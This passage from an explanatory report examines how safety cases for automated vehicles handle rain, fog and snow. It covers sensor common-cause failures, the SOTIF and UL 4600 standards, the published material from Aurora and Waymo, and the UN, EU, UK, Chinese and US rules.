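The claim that the taxi detects its own limit is probably the hardest to support at present. Gyllenhammar and colleagues make a similar claim in their argument, that the sensors' reported capabilities and uncertainties are reliable, and mark it as an open research problem. Two of the three authors work at Zenseact, a company that develops driving software, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

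The sub-claims also depend on one another. Suppose the taxi's software needs three seconds to confirm a loss of range, and rain can shorten the range by 4 metres every second. The range falls by 12 metres before the taxi reacts, so to have 60 metres left when it begins to slow, the taxi has to start confirming the loss at 72 metres. If spray from a lorry can shorten the range by 10 metres every second, it has to start at 90 metres. Once it begins to slow, the taxi must brake hard enough for its stopping distance to shrink as fast as its range. A team that calculates this starting limit from stopping distance alone will set it too low, even if a second team builds an excellent monitor.

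The argument works only if all four sub-claims are true. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 81% confident that all four are true. These confidence figures are matters of opinion. *SCAV'18* (2018), a workshop report on the control of autonomous vehicles, points out that safety cases typically record the judgements of expert committees and come with no guarantee. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that estimates of risk vary with the experience of the engineers who make them. A safety case still depends on these judgements, but it lets others see and dispute them.

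### How an argument can leave out a step

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) gives an example safety argument for driverless trucks that run between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD excludes heavy snowfall, and the top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The example starts from a general template with two sub-claims: the truck correctly determines conditions such as road type and snowfall, and it correctly recognises when those conditions put it outside its ODD.

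Neither sub-claim requires the truck to respond to the snow, so a developer could provide excellent evidence for both even if the truck recognises a blizzard and keeps driving. Loba and colleagues add the missing claim, that recognising an ODD exit leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. They use the omission to show how developers should revise an argument and correct its template.

Their example takes the exclusion of heavy snowfall as given. The evidence could therefore show that the truck obeys its snow limit without showing that the limit is strict enough. The argument about rain above avoids this gap by making the limit itself a claim, but it has no claim about when the taxi may start again. Rain often comes in bursts, and a taxi that sets off in every lull may have to pull over ten times in an hour.

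### What the standards add

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed laser or a loose connector in a lidar. But a lidar that loses range in rain may be working as designed, in which case the standard would not cover the hazard. Zhu explains in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, that this gap mattered less when a human driver could take over.

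ISO 21448 covers situations that a system cannot handle even though nothing in it has failed. Engineers call this the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. They look for weaknesses in the design and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, a lidar may receive only a faint echo from dark clothing, and rain may weaken that echo until the software discards it.

Zhu sorts difficult conditions by whether the problem is the presence or absence of something, its behaviour, or an interaction between several things. Rain on the road would be a problem of presence, a sudden cloudburst would be one of behaviour, and low sun on a wet road would be an interaction. Engineers who test one kind of weather at a time will miss the interactions.

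Faults and weather can also be hazardous in combination. A blocked washer nozzle does no harm on a dry day, but on a wet motorway it can let road spray obscure a sensor that a working nozzle might have kept clear. If one team studies faults only in dry weather and another studies spray only on fault-free vehicles, both may approve a taxi with this hazard. The safety case needs a claim about the combination, because neither team's evidence covers it.

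ISO 21448 also divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: the developer has considered the scenario and the vehicle handles it | Area 2: the developer knows that the vehicle cannot handle it safely |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered the scenario, but the vehicle would handle it | Area 3: nobody has considered it, and the vehicle would not handle it safely |

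Developers try to discover scenarios in Area 3, which moves them to Area 2, and then find a countermeasure, which moves them to Area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes one way to automate the search. AI agents create layouts for a simulator, and the software flags any layout in which the navigation system breaks a safety boundary. Engineers then work on a remedy. The search can reveal weaknesses nobody had thought of, but only those the simulator can reproduce.

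The remedy may be to avoid the scenario. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives icy roads as an example from Area 2, because the company has not designed its trucks to drive on them. Aurora controls the risk by not deploying trucks when roads are icy, and it assigns hazards with an effective countermeasure to Area 1. This countermeasure makes trucks less likely to encounter ice, but the ice remains as dangerous to them as before. The safety case therefore needs evidence about the forecasts and about bridges that freeze before the rest of the road.

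The developer has to deal with the scenarios in Area 3 even though nobody can list them. Under ISO 21448, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises it, testing has to show that the remaining risk from these unknown hazardous scenarios meets the developer's acceptance criteria. The developer also has to monitor vehicles in service. Showing statistically that the risk meets these criteria takes a great deal of driving for rare weather.

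UL 4600 is an American standard for judging safety cases. According to UL, it prescribes topics that a safety case must address but does not set pass or fail criteria for safety or tell developers how to design a vehicle. Assessors check whether the case is what UL calls "reasonably complete and well formed". Two developers with rain limits of 10 mm/h and 50 mm/h could both satisfy UL 4600 if each argued its case properly.

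ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, as well as activities after deployment. ISO published it in April 2025 and has already marked it for revision (ISO, 2025). It exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before its publication, so most automated vehicles on the road today are exempt. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. The taxi's rain limit still has to come from measurements of that taxi, because none of the four standards can supply it.

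### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora has published more of its safety case than most developers. Its framework has five principles: the vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. *Welcome to Safety Case 101* says that hundreds of claims and sub-claims fall under these principles, and that Aurora will write a separate safety case for each use, type of vehicle and ODD. The *Driverless Safety Report*, which Aurora published before its first driverless runs between Dallas and Houston, explains how the trucks deal with bad weather.

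Aurora gives precise limits for wind: sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. It is much less precise about rain. Aurora expects its trucks to drive autonomously in "light to medium rain" at launch or later in 2025, but its report also lists driverless operation in inclement weather as a planned addition for that year. The report does not give a rainfall rate or a minimum detection range.

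To detect problems, Aurora's software constantly assesses the range and quality of each sensor's signal. If rain or dust fouls a sensor, nozzles clean it with high-pressure air and washer fluid. The truck slows down if conditions are too poor for normal driving, and in severe cases it looks for a safe place to stop. Aurora prefers frontage roads just off the highway to the shoulder of a busy freeway. If the problem clears up before the truck gets there, it continues on its route. If the truck has already stopped, a remote assistance specialist has to approve its departure. This approval partly fills the gap about restarting, but the decision still needs a rule for how long the rain must have stopped before the truck leaves.

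The report also says that the company's lidar can detect and track objects more than 450 metres away. A loaded truck cruising at 65 mph (29 m/s) needs about 170 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s² after a one-second delay, so the lidar could lose 60% of its range and still detect objects in time to stop. This margin would be a good basis for an argument about driving in rain, but the report doesn't give the lidar's range for a dark-clothed pedestrian in a downpour.

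Aurora also re-created fatal truck collisions that happened on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the truck that started the collision, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. This is useful evidence about attentive driving, but it would support the claim about rain only if the simulation also reproduced the effects of rain on the sensors.

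Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the safety case itself. The Verge Today quoted a company spokesperson who said that Waymo typically shares the arguments and evidence with regulators rather than publishing them, because they often contain sensitive business information. In a post about weather, Waymo (2019) said that its cars could rely on radar and lidar when something impaired the cameras' view. This is a brief redundancy argument, and such arguments can fail badly in fog.

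### When two sensors fail in the same fog

According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), rain, fog and snow weaken and scatter the signals that cameras, lidar and radar all depend on. The sensors therefore tend to do badly at the same time. This counts against the redundancy argument, which is that if each of two sensors rarely misses a pedestrian, both will almost never miss the same one.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 50% in fog, where a miss means failing to detect someone in time to stop. Fog is present for 1% of driving time, and pedestrians are equally common in fog and clear air. Within each condition, the two sensors' misses are independent.

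Each sensor's average miss rate is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0149, or 1.49%

An engineer who multiplies the two averages gets 0.0149² ≈ 0.00022, or about 0.02%. The taxi would then miss one pedestrian in 4,500. But the correct method is to work out the joint rate in each condition and then take the average:

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.50² ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26%

The taxi actually misses about one pedestrian in 385, which is some twelve times worse. About 96% of those misses happen in fog.

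Multiplying the averages assumes that the two sensors perform independently. Here they don't, because fog degrades both the camera and the lidar, so a poor camera image makes poor lidar performance more likely. Safety engineers call this shared weakness a common cause. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In this example, the covariance is about 0.0024, more than ten times the product of the averages.

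Even the correct average of 0.26% understates the risk to someone crossing the road in fog, where the taxi misses one in four pedestrians. "Fog" may also be too broad a category. If each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians during half of the foggy time and 90% during the other half, each misses 50% in fog on average, but both miss the same pedestrian 41% of the time instead of 25%. The developer has to divide the weather finely enough that the sensors' misses can reasonably be assumed independent within each division.

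The same method can compare possible remedies.

| Design | Pedestrians missed overall | Pedestrians missed in fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and lidar | 0.26% | 25% |
| Camera and two lidars | 0.13% | 12.5% |
| Camera, lidar and a radar that misses 5% in any weather | 0.013% | 1.25% |
| Camera and lidar, avoiding 90% of the fog | 0.035% | 25% |

Adding the radar leaves about a tenth as many missed pedestrians as adding a second lidar, because the radar still works when the other two sensors do not. An engineer who compared only average performance would choose the second lidar, since the radar misses more than three times as many pedestrians as the lidar on average and five times as many in clear air. The 5% figure is invented, and a real radar may struggle to distinguish a pedestrian from other objects. But the calculation shows why a developer should choose a backup sensor for its performance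 in the conditions where the first one fails. Avoiding most of the fog also greatly reduces the number of missed pedestrians, but it does not improve detection in the fog that remains.

Aurora states that its backup systems have "a very small risk of failing at the same time for the same reason". The systems it lists include steering, braking, power and computing, but not sensors. The claim is plausible in fog for the listed systems. Aurora might be able to make a similar argument for sensors, since it describes radar as particularly robust in rain and fog, but it would need to give miss rates for each kind of weather.

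### Bias, gaps and secrecy

A developer usually wants its vehicle to be safe and has a financial stake in concluding that it is. This invites confirmation bias, because people look for results that support the claim and explain away those that do not. Loba and colleagues describe how this can get worse when engineers gather evidence before writing the argument, since they tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they already have. A company with a million miles of driving in dry weather and 300 in rain will find it easy to write a persuasive case about dry roads and say little about rain. Loba and colleagues say that this bias has already led to severe incidents in other fields, and cite the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft.

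They recommend writing the safety argument at the start and developing it alongside the vehicle. The developer could then see where a claim about rain lacks evidence and schedule the missing tests. This is good practice, but the people who produce that evidence still work for the developer.

Independent assessment is a partial check on the safety case. Under UL 4600, developers check their own work and then have an independent assessor review it. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that this assessor may be an employee of the same company. An employee may understand the system better than an outsider but may also have more to lose by rejecting it.

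Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, an outside certification company, had audited its safety case programme. EVMagz reports that the auditors checked the programme against AVSC's best practice for assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows a recognised procedure. It is weaker evidence that its vehicles are safe in bad weather, because a company can follow a sound procedure and still test its lidar on targets that are too easy to detect.

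A harder problem is that no reviewer can confirm that a list of hazards is complete. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to its lists. Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose listing the possible losses instead of the hazards, and setting an acceptable frequency for each. Rain can cause a collision with a pedestrian in countless ways, but all of them belong under "collision with a pedestrian", and a final category can hold any remaining losses, so the list can be complete. The developer still has to estimate how often each loss will occur, and an unknown hazard can make that estimate too low.

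Engineers can use statistics to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose a fleet has recorded 40 dangerous losses of sensing in rain, and engineers have traced them to 12 different triggering conditions, five of which have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides those five by the 40 events, giving roughly a one in eight chance that the next event will have a cause the engineers have not seen before. The estimate holds only if the fleet continues to drive in similar conditions, so it would not apply if the fleet moved from Phoenix to Minneapolis.

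The secrecy of safety cases makes both problems worse for outsiders. Aurora has put the top four levels of its framework online, but the measurements belong at much lower levels. Gyllenhammar and colleagues call the published cases from Waymo and Aurora too vague for other engineers to apply directly. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a regulator that requires a safety case can read it in confidence. But publishing a rain limit, the method used to measure it and the results for a few standard targets would reveal little, and would let independent engineers check the most important numbers.

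### Revising the case after deployment

A safety case can also become wrong after approval, when the software changes or the vehicles operate in new conditions. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). These are measurements that show whether the claims still hold, ideally before anyone is hurt. Loba and colleagues suggest two for their trucks: how often the system fails to detect snowfall, and how often a minimal risk manoeuvre reaches a minimal risk condition.

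Suppose the taxi's safety case assumes that it will fail to detect 1% of the occasions when rain exceeds its limit. After 200 such occasions, the developer would expect two misses. If there have been six, the assumption is probably wrong, because a true rate of 1% would produce six or more less than 2% of the time. The developer can learn this without waiting for a crash. But because the taxi can't report the occasions it missed, the developer needs another record of the rain, such as roadside gauges or a later review of the sensor data by engineers.

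The developer's next step depends on what went wrong. Loba and colleagues distinguish between adjusting an indicator's threshold and changing the argument itself. Early in a deployment, the threshold may simply have been a poor guess. But if the taxi is failing to detect dangerous rain, the developer has to tighten the ODD or improve the sensors, and then rewrite the claims that depended on them. The developer may be tempted to adjust the threshold instead, since that is easy and keeps the taxis running. To guard against this, the developer can decide before launch how many missed detections it will accept before taking the fleet off wet roads.

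## What regulators require

Countries differ in how closely their regulators examine a developer's safety case. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle, and the regulator investigates later if there are signs of a defect. In 2026 the United Nations adopted rules for automated driving systems (ADS) that governments can use under either arrangement.

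### The UN rules and their dates

Governments agree on common vehicle rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). On 24 June 2026, the forum voted for two sets of rules with matching technical requirements. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that twelve members voted for GTR 26, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and three abstained.

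The votes did not immediately change national law. GTR 26 has been in the UN's registry since 24 June, but each member decides how much of it to write into its own law. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published by the US regulator NHTSA on the draft, a member that cannot adopt the rules tells the forum why in writing.

R185 will take longer to enter into force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of adoption, probably at the end of January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework would enter into force in roughly a month, but that cannot be right for R185.

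Mutual recognition could cause problems in winter. If an authority in a country with mild winters approves a taxi whose ODD includes snow, countries with far harsher winters would in principle have to recognise that approval. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked in January whether the provision on authorities' competence also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant one, which makes the granting authority's understanding of snow very important.

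The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a similar concern about a draft EU rule, arguing that an audit was not enough to show that a vehicle would obey another country's traffic rules. It wanted checks in real driving in that country. The argument seems to apply at least as well to snow, because snow is harder to describe in a document than a speed limit.

### Weather in the ODD and the safety case

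The UN rules require the manufacturer to describe the weather and lighting in its ODD, along with geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits and other traffic. But they do not specify which weather the ODD must include. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of GTR 26, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer could accept fog down to a visibility of 60 metres or exclude fog entirely, and would have to justify either choice in its safety case.

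The requirements for driving are qualitative too. The ADS must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to the driving task, and its behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Fog makes that phrase hard to apply. If an automated taxi stops in a live lane because fog has sharply reduced its sensing range, and a lorry runs into it, an investigator could blame the taxi for stopping there or the lorry driver for going too fast.

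The safety case has to show that the automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, the set of procedures it uses to control safety from development through years of service. Both internal and external auditors have to check these procedures periodically.

For bad weather, the most demanding requirement is probably coverage, meaning how fully the tests represent the conditions in the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions of R185 on coverage. A manufacturer must explain how its tests provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the metrics and targets it used to decide what was reasonable. The tests must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, failures such as a broken sensor, and situations in which the vehicle has to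 begin a fallback.

An authority can reject a safety case if its evidence does not reasonably cover the foreseeable conditions in the intended area of operation. These include conditions at and beyond the limits of the ODD, so a developer that excludes fog from the ODD still has to test what its vehicle does in fog.

Under R185, assessors consider real-world driving together with simulation and track tests, so Foretellix overstates the requirement when it claims that "miles driven is not evidence". Foretellix sells software that measures coverage and has an interest in making the requirement sound strict. Still, a mileage total with no record of the weather would be poor evidence of coverage.

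The manufacturer chooses its own coverage metric, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a taxi's ODD allows rain of up to 10 mm/h and the manufacturer has tested it only at 1 mm/h. If the manufacturer treats rain as one condition, its tests cover the whole range. If it divides the range into light, moderate and heavy rain, the same tests cover a third. If it weights each condition by driving time in a city where roads are dry 95% of the time, it can report 95% coverage without having tested in rain. Because R185 requires the manufacturer to disclose its method, a competent assessor should notice how the metric affects the result. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold, so the assessor still has to decide how much coverage is reasonable.

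### Losing a sensor or leaving the ODD

The rules treat a failed sensor and a change in the weather differently. The June amendments listed by UNECE require the manufacturer to describe how each ADS feature responds to failures. The feature might begin a fallback, rely on redundant or diverse systems, or disable some of its automated functions. For example, a taxi with a broken lidar might continue on radar and cameras, or lose its motorway feature until a technician repairs the lidar.

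Slush on a working lidar doesn't fit well into either the failure or the ODD-exit category. According to Foretellix, R185 defines a failure situation as one in which a system fault, such as a sensor or computer failure, compromises the driving task. The lidar has no fault, and the weather may still be inside the ODD. A careful manufacturer would test for slush anyway, but one that follows the categories mechanically could leave it out of both its failure and ODD-exit tests.

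When the vehicle leaves its ODD, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition, unless a human takes over. The forum's experts have not settled what this involves, and part of their debate concerns a guidance document that explains the two regulations. UNECE describes the May draft as offering explanations and examples without adding obligations. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists discussion by the World Forum for November 2026 and possible adoption for March 2027, so R185 will probably enter into force about two months before its guidance is final.

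GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts reached a compromise on how the guidance describes operation outside the ODD, replacing "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and "the ADS" with "an ADS feature". The first change is sensible for weather because fog can form around a moving taxi without anyone breaking a rule. The second is useful because when rain takes a car's motorway feature outside its ODD, another feature may still be able to drive the car to a side road.

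A more serious disagreement was about where vehicles should stop. The UN rules distinguish features that rely on a human fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). Draft guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard when stopping. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected that after an ODD exit both types must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. SAE's position is easier to defend in fog. The lower standard would apply to vehicles such as driverless taxis, which most need a good stopping place because nobody on board can move them out of a live lane.

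Days later, another proposal recommended removing a related explanation of how fallback differs between the two types. The reason UNECE gives is that the experts had not fully explored certain differences and preferred to leave them for the next phase of work.

A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists open questions for that phase about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what the vehicle must do afterwards. It also sets out three ways to record what happens after an ADSF-2 feature leaves its ODD. Until the experts choose one, investigators may find different records from different manufacturers after similar crashes in fog.

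Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed that, in vehicles with a fallback user, the ADS must start a fallback to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a handover. Suppose the user needs ten seconds to take over, and the car is travelling at 25 m/s when it detects a fog bank 100 metres ahead. The car would enter the fog after four seconds and be 150 metres inside it by the end of the handover. Under the proposal, it would start the fallback immediately instead of attempting the handover.

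A draft UNECE amendment limits braking during a fallback to 4 m/s², one of the few numbers in the annexes. Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react, which is especially useful in fog, but it lengthens the stop. From 25 m/s, a vehicle needs 78 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and 52 metres at 6 m/s². On snow, where the tyres may provide only 2 m/s², the limit makes no difference.

### Confirmatory tests and reports from service

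An authority can audit the manufacturer, ask for demonstrations or require additional tests instead of accepting the manufacturer's evidence as it stands. Under the June amendments, the detailed provisions on track testing apply when someone conducts or requires a confirmatory track test, which implies that GTR 26 does not require one in every case. The amendments also require the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation tool and identify its limitations. For example, a fog model might dim the camera image but leave the lidar data unchanged.

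A confirmatory test can expose a false claim, but a few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. A taxi that fails to stop for one test dummy in five in fog would still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An authority that can do only a few runs should probably test in the conditions where the safety case looks weakest, rather than in a typical sample of the ODD.

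R185's requirements and its instructions to assessors also don't fully match. A second British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. It raised the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until the experts decide, two authorities could check different things in the same safety case.

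After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant occurrences. In comments to NHTSA on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Draft guidance also covers maintenance and repair. GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal to list failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as an example of a reportable issue. A workshop that refits a lidar at the wrong angle could create a hazard that appears only when rain shortens the lidar's range.

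Vehicles also need a data recorder. The June amendments require it to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 25 m/s, the taxi would cover 175 metres in the seven seconds before a crash, which should be enough to show how thick the fog looked just beforehand. But if the fog had been building up for a minute, the taxi would have driven 1.5 km through it, and the images would not show when it should first have slowed down. Investigators would need other data from the vehicle to establish that.

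### The older lane-keeping rule and the EU regulation

UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), the lane-keeping rule whose 150-metre detection range was used to calculate a weather limit, relies more on numbers. It defines a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision, according to WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*, an encyclopedia page that quotes the regulation. This threshold suits a dry road. On snow, a car that can brake at only 2 m/s² will hit an obstacle if avoiding it takes 3 m/s². Software that calculates the braking needed from speed and distance alone would not class this collision as imminent, because 3 m/s² is below the threshold.

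R157 also leaves room for judgement. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In the text reproduced by Lexploria, the manufacturer demonstrates this partly through set tests and partly through an inspection of its safety approach, particularly for conditions the tests do not include. If the tests take place in clear weather, the argument that the system is safe in fog depends on the inspection.

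The EU has its own regulation for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It is in force, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The regulation sets performance requirements and tests. According to its preamble, manufacturers must also provide documentation showing that their automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks, because these systems are complex.

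The regulation has separate requirements for driving at ODD boundaries, driving with failures, and minimal risk manoeuvres. In an annex, the European Commission also sets out how to derive test scenarios from the ODD, first "logical" and then "concrete" ones. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as visibility of 60 to 200 metres while a pedestrian crosses, and a concrete scenario picks a value from each range. The test result may depend heavily on that choice, since a vehicle that passes at 180 metres may fail at 70.

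The Commission's research centre published several guides because it was unclear how to apply these requirements. One of them, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), has an addendum on type-approval testing and the operational design domain (ODD).

In the 2026 amendment, the European Commission also revised the definition of automated valet parking to cover systems with or without sensors installed in the surroundings. Sensors under the roof of a car park would stay clear when snow covers the ones on the car, but they do not help on the road outside.

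### Britain and China

In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended two stages, approval of the vehicle and then authorisation for self-driving. The Scottish Law Commission also lists "standards must be measurable" in the report's contents, among the views of those it consulted. The Automated Vehicles Act kept authorisation as a separate decision. Authorisation must specify the circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself, so it is the natural place for a weather limit. An R185 approval could presumably supply much of the technical evidence, but ministers would still have to decide whether a vehicle approved for fog elsewhere drives like a careful and competent person on a foggy British road.

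China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about how a vehicle stops. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published it on 30 July 2026, and that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries. When a Level 3 user fails to take over, the vehicle must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must be able to change lanes and must turn on its hazard lights. Level 4 vehicles must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in the lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

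This order of preference gives engineers a clearer target than "a safe location" does, but severity of failure is a hard criterion to apply in fog. A taxi with no fault should presumably stop at the roadside, yet it may not have enough sensing range to find a gap there. China also requires someone to restart the vehicle after such a stop before a Level 3 system can reactivate, although that person does not have to check the weather.

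China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit its regulatory system. A country that wants more fixed requirements than the UN text contains can therefore add them in its national rules.

| Rules | Status | What they fix | What they leave to judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTR 26 and R185 | GTR 26 in the UN registry since June 2026; R185 due in January 2027 | Weather in the ODD description; a safety case; recorded images for seven seconds either side of an event | The weather limit itself; reasonable coverage; unreasonable risk |
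| R157 (lane keeping) | In force | Detection range of 150 metres at 130 km/h; braking threshold of 5 m/s² | Which collisions are foreseeable and preventable |
| EU 2022/1426 | In force, as amended in 2026 | Requirements and tests for ODD boundaries, failures and minimal risk manoeuvres | Choice of concrete scenarios; unreasonable risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024; safety provisions not yet in force in June 2026 | Authorisation must name the permitted circumstances | How a careful and competent driver would behave |
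| China's GB 44721:2026 | New types from July 2027; all types from July 2028 | Preferred stopping places; hazard lights; restart after a Level 3 stop | When a failure is severe enough to justify stopping in the lane |

### The United States

The United States voted for GTR 26 but has no equivalent rule. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding and must by federal law be specific and objective. Sidley expects that the country "almost certainly" will not copy the UN text into federal law. A requirement for "reasonable coverage" would fit badly into this system, because a manufacturer could not certify compliance without knowing what an official would later consider reasonable.

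NHTSA can investigate suspected defects and seek recalls, and it is investigating Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility. Its 2021 Standing General Order also requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system. These powers let NHTSA respond when a vehicle performs badly in fog, but they do not require the developer to prove its performance beforehand.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. The fifteen potential chapters include ones on the safety case, work zones, remote assistance and safety monitoring. Weather does not have its own chapter, although it could come up under system capabilities or testing.

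In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390). According to Sidley, the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and aims to replace the current state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

State rules are how weather limits can become permit conditions in the United States. California's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot excluded "heavy" rain and fog but did not define them in millimetres or metres, so the company had to interpret the limit. The state could still withdraw the permit if the company ignored its conditions, whereas a company can change a limit that exists only in its own safety case. If Congress replaced state permits, this check would be lost unless NHTSA received a similar power.

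Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products, wants state and local governments to keep their role. In its December 2024 survey, 52% of American adults thought local government should keep the power to decide whether and how automated vehicles use local roads, and 21% disagreed. Local knowledge is valuable in winter, but it would be hard for a developer to run lorries between states if each state defined heavy snow differently. A federal rule could set the definitions and still let states decide where the lorries may drive in snow.

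### Safety cases or fixed tests

These differences reflect a dispute about how much a regulator can rely on a manufacturer's argument. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative acknowledged that the UN rules depend more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, welcomed this and told the World Forum that the safety-case approach, together with established international standards, ensures a high level of safety and leaves flexibility for innovation.

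Flexible requirements have advantages for bad weather. An authority might learn little about a vehicle that relies on radar from a test designed around cameras. A single fog test would also apply the same standard to a shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h and a lorry on a motorway. Simple rules about driving behaviour need exceptions too, because most people would accept that a car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone. Developers also have an incentive to tune their vehicles to a fixed test, so a car could learn to recognise the standard dummy in the standard fog but still miss, for example, a child with an umbrella.

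Consumer Reports accepts much of the UN approach, including the safety case. But it objects that comparison with a hypothetical competent and careful driver is not enough without objective criteria that manufacturers could use to certify their vehicles and NHTSA could use to check them. It also wants independent assessment, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". This concern is stronger in the United States than in Europe, where an authority reads the safety case before approving the vehicle.

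The organisation also asks that reports from service state whether the ADS was outside its ODD, whether a relevant system failed, whether the vehicle asked a human to intervene or began a minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether it had remote help. It asks companies to report the miles driven with the ADS engaged. This information would make the record much more useful, but to calculate a crash rate in fog, NHTSA would need to know how many of those miles were in fog.

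In the December 2024 survey, 59% of adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles can detect and respond to other road users and objects as well as a human driver, and another 20% somewhat supported it. The survey is evidence of what people expect from a regulator, but whether a vision test would predict crashes depends on its design.

A regulator could avoid some of the industry's objections by specifying the outcome and letting developers use any technology, including any mix of sensors, to achieve it. For instance, it could place a dummy in dark clothing in artificial fog with a visibility of 60 metres, and let each vehicle choose its own speed above a set minimum. A vehicle would pass if it stopped short of the dummy in at least 29 of 30 runs. A vehicle that fails to stop one time in five would have about a 1% chance of passing, while one that fails one time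 in a hundred would have about a 96% chance. The regulator could vary the dummy's position and clothing to make the test harder to game.

Such a test would be a minimum standard and could not replace the safety case, because it covers only one kind of fog and one kind of obstacle. It should probably apply even to vehicles whose ODD excludes fog, perhaps at a lower minimum speed. The regulator would need good measurements of what each sensor can still detect in fog in order to set the 60 metres and the minimum speed sensibly.

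## Laboratory and test-track measurements of sensors

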